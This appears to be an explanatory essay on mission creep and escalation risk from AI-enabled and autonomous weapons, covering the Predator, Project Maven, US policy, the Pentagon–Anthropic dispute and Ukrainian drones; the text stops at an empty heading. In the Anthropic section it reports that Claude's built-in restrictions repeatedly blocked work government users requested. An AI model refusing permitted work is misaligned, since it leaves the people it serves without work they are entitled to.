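# Mission Creep and Escalation Risks from AI-Enabled Weapons

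## What autonomous weapons are, and what mission creep and escalation mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles faster than a crew could react, and object-recognition software has since extended autonomy to small drones. Two worries that recur in military and diplomatic debate about these weapons are mission creep and escalation. Mission creep is the growth of a weapon's use or behaviour beyond what its users first authorised. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Mission creep can lead to escalation because a weapon that attacks something outside its authorisation may give an opponent reason to retaliate, and the opponent cannot easily tell whether the attack was intended.

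### Who picks the target

Most discussions start from the US Department of Defense's definition. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs these weapons in the US armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that "human" was dropped, but the change matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive may change again. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the president signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it.

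The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, adopted a similar test in 2021, defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The committee adds that sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general "target profile", so the person who launched the weapon does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

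Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the US categories are based on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A fairly crude device can therefore qualify even if a very advanced one does not. The service also notes that no definition has international agreement.

People usually describe the operator's role in terms of a loop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three roles. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can stop an attack the machine has begun, and a human out of the loop can do neither.

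HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar transmitters, keeps a human in the loop, though nobody steers it after launch. It flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so the crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they know or strongly suspect. A person has chosen that radar and would have to make a new decision to attack a different one.

The crew of a Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, is on the loop. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at missiles while sailors watch and can order it to stop. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons then able to find and attack targets on their own were defensive systems like this one, meant to be used under supervision when an attack is too fast for people to respond.

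The Israeli Harpy operates with humans out of the loop. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It can search for radars for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a rough idea of where the radars might be.

American policy classifies the Phalanx and the Harpy as autonomous and HARM as semi-autonomous. Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a human has already chosen, also counts as semi-autonomous. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for distinguishing this "last mile" software from systems that run a whole engagement, because objections to one often don't hold for the other.

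### The mandate, and three ways past it

A weapon's mandate is the kinds of target its users have authorised it to attack, in what area, for how long and for what purpose. Target type, area and duration are easy to encode in software. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that people fix all three for a loitering weapon before launch. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to finish an attack within the time and area commanders intended, or else break off or ask an operator.

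Purpose is much harder to program. Scharre imagines an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a tense standoff, before anyone has fired. It detects a real enemy radar and destroys it. The drone has stayed within every programmed limit, but it may have started the fighting its owners were trying to avoid.

Limits on target type can also be looser than they look. Under the US directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt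 them one at a time, and a mandate with such a gap can expand without anyone breaking a rule.

Mission creep in the strict sense happens in one of three ways. In the first, leaders assign the weapon new tasks, as they did with the Predator drone. This is common in war and often sensible. As a safeguard, the United States requires a new review by senior officials whenever an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, which is also when leaders tend to assign new tasks.

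Mission creep can also come from relaxing the rules on human approval, which requires no new task and hardly any new equipment. The arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones with an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. If so, a change of orders, perhaps with a change of settings, would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this.

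Human approval can also become a formality while the rule requiring it remains in place. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scharre quotes US Army researchers who saw in air-defence crews an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" that in effect handed control to the machine. Wood and colleagues list automation bias among the common objections to software that only recommends targets. Too little trust can also be dangerous. In 2009, ice on the airspeed sensors of Air France 447 caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots took over, misread what the aircraft was doing, and stalled an airliner that had been flying normally.

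In the remaining route, the system itself acts outside its limits. Bugs and breakdowns can cause this, as can conditions nobody tested for. For example, eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Software that learns from examples also makes errors no person would make. In a 2015 experiment, image-recognition networks identified patterns of wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An enemy can also make a system act outside its limits by spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor or navigation receiver.

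Mission creep can occur because a general widens the target list or because a weapon has a faulty sensor. A firmer chain of command helps only with the first problem, and better testing only with the second, so anyone who cites a past case has to say which cause was responsible.

### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation happens when at least one side believes the conflict has crossed a threshold. More violence doesn't always have that effect. An army may fire twice as many shells this week as last without either side thinking the war has changed. Because thresholds are beliefs, the two sides may also disagree about where they lie. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

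Vertical escalation intensifies a conflict through new kinds of weapons or targets, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation spreads it to new areas, as when American forces crossed from Vietnam into Cambodia. Many acts of escalation do both.

Intent matters more here than direction. Escalation is deliberate when those responsible know they are crossing a threshold and think it worthwhile, as when Germany gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when they act on purpose but do not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, worked out the best-known example in the 1980s. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt missile submarines in the Arctic. With their warning system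 crippled and their means of nuclear retaliation shrinking, Soviet leaders might have read this as preparation for a nuclear first strike and used their own nuclear weapons before losing them. Inadvertent escalation did occur in the Korean War in 1950. As United Nations forces drove north, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war, which it then did.

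Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. Both sides then escalated deliberately. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

An autonomous weapon could contribute to any of these kinds of escalation. The escalation would be accidental if a software fault caused a drone to sink the wrong ship, and inadvertent if the drone worked perfectly but flew over waters its owners did not realise the other side would fight for. Each kind needs a different remedy. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they cannot deter a malfunction, and they do little about a misunderstanding until somebody has cleared it up.

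MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but that history offers few examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorisation. This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could start a war by itself. It is a weaker objection to concerns about escalation short of war or within a war already under way, and its evidence comes from a past in which people fired nearly all the shots.

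Whether an accident escalates depends largely on the state of the crisis when it occurs. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose one side values peace at W, striking first at F and being struck first at S, and let p be its estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is better than striking as long as p is smaller than (W − F) / (W − S). With invented values of 0 for W, −50 for F and −100 for S, that threshold is 50 per cent. If new weapons make a first strike so effective that F rises to −20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and a false alarm that the government would once have waited out could now lead it to attack.

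Autonomy could raise or lower these numbers. Fast weapons that destroy an enemy's radars and launchers make going first more attractive. But an uncrewed patrol boat can be lost without anyone dying, which may leave leaders freer to do nothing. In a flash war, a hypothetical escalation between automated systems that react faster than people can intervene, leaders would have no time to revise p.

### What a failing weapon can do before someone stops it

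Scharre asks how much more dangerous an autonomous weapon is than the same weapon with a human in the loop, leaving aside legal and moral questions. He divides risk into the probability of losing control and the consequences, and his argument concerns the consequences. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do, if it fails, before a human regains control. This depends on the weapon's armament, targets, speed of attack, ammunition, and range, and on how long people need to notice and correct the fault.

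He compares four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that the seeker in each one mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | What the fault can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew, before launch | At most one wrong target, within a narrow view and a few minutes |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | At most one wrong target per weapon, anywhere in a wide area for over two and a half hours; recall may be impossible |
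| Reusable drone, human approves each strike | The operator, from data the drone sends back | One stray missile, after which the operator can halt the attacks |
| Reusable drone, no approval | The drone | Wrong targets until the ammunition runs out, over 8 to 24 hours and perhaps thousands of miles |

A flaw does more harm when many identical weapons share it. Suppose twenty drones of the last kind each carry four missiles and can fire one every ten minutes. A shared flaw can cause eighty wrong shots if their owners need an hour to regain control, or twenty if they need ten minutes. Human gunners also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

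Scharre's argument is about rare, large failures. He concedes that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than a human-controlled one, so a military that cares about average performance could still prefer autonomy. Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily solve the problem. Scharre compares a human on the loop of a very fast system to an inattentive passenger who may grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, and calls this "the illusion of control". Putting a human in the loop takes time, which a ship does not have when a missile is seconds away.

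### Whether accidents are normal

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in some systems, even with good engineering and discipline. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

His chief example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one,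 in a control room with some 2,000 alarms.

The opposing school studies organisations that run dangerous technology with few disasters. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. They attributed these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of errors and a willingness to let junior people halt an operation. Space shuttle engineers had comparable success with software, reducing the known errors in about 500,000 lines of code to zero.

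Scharre treats the shuttle as an exception, because the method took too much labour to extend to larger programs. By his figures, rigorous testing elsewhere has left 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of accidents and near misses in forces that took safety very seriously, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's view. But no warhead exploded by accident, and the optimists can reasonably claim some credit for that. Part of the disagreement is also hard to settle with evidence, because any risk above zero becomes a near certainty over enough time. Calling an accident inevitable is therefore of little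 use to a commander without an estimate of how often to expect one.

Perrow's view is probably closer to right for autonomous weapons because, unlike reactors or air traffic control, they face an enemy who is looking for the combination of faults that the designers missed. Reliable organisations also learn by repeating the same task under similar conditions. A naval gun with decades of service and one narrow job comes fairly close to providing that repetition, but a new drone does not, because its software and opponents both change from month to month.

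### Three tests for a historical analogy

Most evidence about these dangers is historical, and much of it concerns machines that were not autonomous weapons. The Three Mile Island accident can illustrate the tests such a case must pass before it counts as evidence.

First, the analogy to the plant applies only to weapons with a human on the loop. The plant's operators were watching a system that moved too fast and reported its own state wrongly. A crew supervising an automatic gun could face the same problem, but the operators of a Harpy could not, because they are not supervising anything.

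A difference between a reactor accident and a weapon failure matters only if it affects the mechanism being compared. Three Mile Island involved no enemy, which makes it a milder case than war. Limited ammunition, on the other hand, makes the weapon the milder case, because a single Harpy can destroy only one thing however badly it fails.

The last question is whether someone picked the case because it turned out badly or well. Textbooks cover Three Mile Island because its core partly melted, and they leave out the reactors that ran without incident that year. False nuclear alarms have the opposite bias, because historians can study only the ones that did not end in nuclear war. A single case can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often to expect it requires a count of the times the same equipment worked, which armed forces seldom publish.

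## How the Predator drone and Project Maven outgrew their first tasks

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in the 2020 Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that once armed forces own a new class of weapon, "its use will incrementally expand". He thought this too obvious to need historical evidence, but he described three pressures behind it: commanders worry about falling behind their rivals, manufacturers want sales, and machines act faster than the people supervising them.

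Two American programmes have run long enough to test the claim. The Predator drone started as an unarmed surveillance aircraft and was later armed and used to kill people its operators couldn't name. Project Maven started as software for labelling drone video and now helps to plan air strikes. In both cases people, rather than malfunctioning machines, widened the mandate.

### The Predator, from watching to signature strikes

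General Atomics, a Californian company, first flew the Predator in 1994. It could stay in the air for about a day while a crew on the ground flew it and watched its video. In 1995 the Pentagon sent it to the Balkans to observe Bosnian Serb forces without risking a pilot. Over the next 17 years, six decisions removed the limits on its use.

| Date | Who decided | Reason given | Limit that fell away |
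|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US Air Force, urged on by General John Jumper, its commander in Europe | Drone crews over Kosovo could see targets but struggled to describe them to pilots of crewed jets | The drone only watched. With a laser, it could mark targets for other aircraft |
| 2000–2001 | Jumper, by then head of Air Combat Command | Targets moved before jets could arrive | The drone carried no weapons |
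| September 2001 | President George W. Bush, in a secret order to the CIA, and Congress, which authorised force | The attacks of 11 September | The armed drone was still only a test project |
| November 2002 | The Bush administration, with Yemen's consent | An al-Qaeda leader in Yemen was out of reach of arrest | Strikes stayed inside the Afghan war zone |
| 2008 | Bush, and then President Barack Obama, who kept the policy | Militants in Pakistan's tribal areas were attacking US troops in Afghanistan | The CIA had to know whom it was attacking |
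| 2012 | Obama | Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch was seizing territory and plotting against airliners | Strikes on unidentified people were confined to Pakistan |

Officials thought hard about arming the Predator. In autumn 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and one filmed a tall man in white robes whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden. Cruise missiles launched from submarines would have needed hours to reach him, which was a strong reason to arm the drone. Government lawyers first had to decide whether this would break the 1987 treaty banning medium-range ground-launched missiles. They concluded that it would not, because an aircraft designed to return was not a missile. A week before the September 11 attacks, according to the 9/11 Commission, CIA director George Tenet was still questioning whether someone in his job should operate an armed drone.

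The Predator first fired in combat on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. Four months later, a Predator strike killed three men near Zhawar Kili, a former al-Qaeda base, apparently because one was tall and the others seemed to defer to him. Local people told reporters that the men had been collecting scrap metal.

The CIA later made a policy of signature strikes, which are attacks on people whom the operators cannot identify but whose behaviour resembles that of militants. The signs reportedly included loading weapons onto lorries bound for the Afghan border and visiting a suspected training camp. The US government never published its criteria.

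Behaviour is weak evidence that someone is a militant in places where many civilians carry guns. On 17 March 2011 drones hit an open-air meeting at Datta Khel in Pakistan's tribal areas, killing about forty people. American officials maintained that the dead were militants. Pakistani officials and relatives of the dead said elders had gathered to settle a dispute over a mine, with a few Taliban present. In January 2015 a strike on a compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had watched the compound for hundreds of hours without realising the hostages were inside.

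There is no agreed count of the dead. In 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled press and local reports, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period. For Pakistan alone, from 2004 to 2018, the Bureau counted 430 strikes and 424 to 969 civilian deaths, while New America, a Washington think tank, put civilian deaths at 245 to 303. These figures cover both the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, and no public count separates signature strikes from strikes on named people.

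Some uncertainty would remain even with better reporting. If the operators did not know who was in a vehicle, they may have had no way to classify the bodies afterwards. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence cleared him. The government denied this in its 2016 release.

The strikes spread the conflict to new countries (horizontal escalation), a step successive presidents took deliberately. The strikes did not lead to war between the United States and Pakistan, whose leaders had privately agreed to many of the early ones while condemning them in public. Crewed American aircraft caused a sharper crisis in November 2011 by killing 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts, after which Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for seven months. In January 2020, a Reaper drone killed the Iranian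 general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops five days later. In both cases, the choice of target seems to have mattered more than whether the aircraft had a pilot. War games offer better evidence than these cases do on whether leaders use force more readily when no pilot is at risk.

### Project Maven, from labels to targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted software to go through it for the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the project used convolutional neural networks, a kind of image-recognition software, to find and classify possible targets. Google, which the Pentagon brought in as a partner, described its part as non-offensive.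 It left in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir took over.

By then the software was already in war zones. It reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after the project began, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

A case Shabibi describes shows how easily a detection by Maven can lead to an attack. In 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a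 second review. Maven had only detected a vehicle, and the commander had little time during the raid to find out who was in it.

Shabibi also analysed early strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The analysis is a useful check on claims that AI makes bombing more precise, but it cannot show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have had the same effect, and the number of strikes Maven assisted is still secret.

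Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video, radar, satellite images and text on one screen, so that staff can move from detecting something to planning an attack on it. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the results at every step. Her command had also tried software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but it did worse than human planners. NATO has since adopted Maven. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems in the US armed forces.

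In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that went well beyond sorting video. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Hegseth wanted AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three to four minutes over the month. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many officers work in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. Hiebert cites reports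 in The Wall Street Journal and Axios that Maven was also using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, strike planning and simulated battles.

The public record does not show how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how long people took to approve them or how often they refused. It therefore can't establish whether human approval had become a formality. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly did what their makers intended and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the burden on human analysts to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

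A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab raised the same concern. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His view is informed but is not evidence that Maven proposed the school as a target.

Trump chose to escalate by starting the war, but Maven may have affected what leaders expected from it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems are built to generate as many targets as possible and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

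### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would probably not have stopped either programme. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, and Scharre led the working group that drafted it. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve certain ones. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security notes, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

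A 2017 amendment to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references. The 2023 edition also kept the core of the policy, according to the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Three senior officials must now approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers.

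The Department of Defense would have exempted the Predator from this review as a semi-autonomous weapon because a human chose its targets. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones like the Predator's Hellfire missiles. Nor does it cover systems that are not weapons, and Maven is arguably one of these, even though a strike may begin with something Maven finds. Just Security says it is similarly unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders fit in the Pentagon's categories.

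There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had been reviewed because nobody had proposed one that needed approval. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon has not ruled out doing so, and one project, Whiplash, is developing armed autonomous jet skis.

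The policy began to move faster in 2026. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring it to review the new version every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The officials setting it up want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They wrote that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws in time.

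Some in Congress want a firmer limit. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

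### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had written into its contract a ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation, which followed in March, bars the armed forces and their contractors from using Claude, although the Pentagon had six months to remove the model from its systems.

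Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. The Pentagon had some evidence for this concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

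Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and the courts have split on them. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

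On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which is now the only one of the two that stands. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. It held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

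Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

Contract limits had done little to keep language models away from targeting. Anthropic refused to let Claude run weapons that choose their own targets, but Claude was reportedly helping people plan strikes inside Maven. OpenAI, which reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation, restricts its models to cloud computers so that nobody can build them into a weapon. A model running in the cloud can still help choose targets.

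### Whether use always expands

Defenders of these programmes can answer Sharkey that there was no mission creep, because Congress authorised force in 2001, presidents approved the major changes in drone policy, and government lawyers reviewed them. Officials also sometimes tightened the rules, as in 2013, when Obama required near certainty that a strike outside active war zones would kill no civilians. By the Bureau's count, strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, and it has recorded none there since 2018. Defenders can argue that the strikes would not have stopped this way if nobody had controlled the programme's expansion.

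Accountability for the Predator's expanding role was weak. Signature strikes, which targeted unidentified people based on their behavior, were secret, so voters could not judge them, and human rights lawyers disputed their legality. Officials also compared each new use of the drone with the previous one, and no one had to defend the whole change from watching Bosnian Serb forces to killing unidentified men in Pakistan. Decisions that are each lawful and reasonable can still lead to a use that officials would have rejected at the start.

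Sharkey's claim also fails as a general law. The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone that first flew in 1998, has stayed unarmed. Sharkey's own examples include the X-47B, which he described as a long-range uncrewed fighter for aircraft carriers, but by 2016 the US Navy had given up on a carrier strike drone and decided to buy an uncrewed tanker to refuel other aircraft. People remember the Predator because it changed so much, which makes it a poor guide to how often such changes happen.

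The Phalanx gun is a better test, because American policy classes it as autonomous. It entered service in 1980 to protect ships from missiles. The navy later added a camera and infrared sensor for use against small boats and helicopters, and from 2005 the army mounted it on trailers in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Despite these new targets, it is still a short-range defensive gun supervised by a crew more than four decades later. Sharkey did not count it as fully autonomous, because it is local and defensive, does not target people, and depends on someone switching it on in an emergency.

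Even so, the official category that covers such guns has grown. The 2012 directive waived senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack, and the 2023 edition extended the waiver to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The Phalanx probably kept its original task because of its design. Its range is only about a mile and it cannot go looking for targets, so no order could turn it into a weapon for hunting people in another country. The Predator could already fly for a day and watch a house for hours. Once it carried a missile, only orders limited whom it could kill, and presidents could change those orders in secret.

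Sharkey's prediction is therefore most plausible for weapons that can do much more than their orders allow. Long-range autonomous drones fit that description, and jamming in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to let them choose targets. Arming the Predator took new hardware and months of tests, whereas a drone such as the Altius may need little more than new orders. Physical limits such as short range or a small fuel tank would be harder to remove, but they would also make the drone less useful. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also suggests that it dislikes limits it cannot lift in the middle of a war.

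## Drones in Ukraine: from holding a target to choosing one

In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers were flying shop-bought hobby drones, and volunteers taught them to share the video over Google Meet. Both armies then learned to jam the radio links, which Euromaidan Press (2025), a Ukrainian news site, dates to 2023. It dates Russia's drones steered through fibre-optic cable to 2024, and a race for drones that need no link to 2025. A cable keeps the pilot in control, but the drone has to carry it and can fly only as far as it reaches. Software needs only a light computer to run it, so both sides have kept adding it, and each addition has taken a decision away from the pilot.

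### How jamming removes the pilot

The small explosive drones most used by both sides send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. A jammer can block both signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Hills and the curve of the earth can also cut the link as a drone descends towards its target. Without onboard software to guide it, the drone then crashes or drifts off, and nothing takes over the pilot's choice of what to attack.

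Terminal guidance is the first remedy for jamming. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on, and software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law test this on an old Lada. After lock-on, the drone dived by itself, and the operator took back control just before impact to save the car for the next trial. The operator could do this because the link still worked. Under jamming, the pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack.

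This loss grows as the software improves. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, drones could at first recognise targets from 300 metres away. The range has since reached about 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 and 2 kilometres in 72, which is long enough for much to change around a parked lorry.

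Jammers also drown out satellite navigation signals, which are faint by the time they reach the ground. A drone can instead film the land below and match it against stored images. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes such drones for Ukraine, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the matching is only one of about three dozen things that have to work together. If the drone flies the whole way without a link, nobody can call it back, so people can only judge whether the attack makes sense before launch. Even when the target is fixed, such as a fuel depot, the people near it may have changed by the time the drone arrives.

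Terrain matching can't find a vehicle that has moved since launch, so the software has to look for one. Developers train it on labelled pictures to sort what the camera sees into categories such as "military truck" or "person". It gives each object a score and attacks one that passes a set threshold. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said in an interview reported by the Kharkiv newsroom Gwara Media (2026) that an operator can send such a drone in some direction with instructions to attack the first warehouse it sees. People still set the category, the area and the threshold, but they no longer choose the object and may never learn which one the drone attacked.

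Some reports of drones making decisions describe something short of choosing a target. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in 2025 three Ukrainian drones decided among themselves when to attack a Russian position. People seem to have chosen the position.

A drone that can hold a target needs little new hardware to choose one, because the same camera and small computer can do both. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms sell the software in modules that fit many kinds of drone. An update or a changed setting can therefore remove the human from the decision. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan says that "Terminator", an autonomous mode on some Ukrainian drones, switches on when the drone loses its link, well beyond Ukrainian lines. If he is right, enemy jamming determines when human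 control ends, and a commander who launches such a drone has authorised an autonomous attack before knowing whether one will be necessary.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

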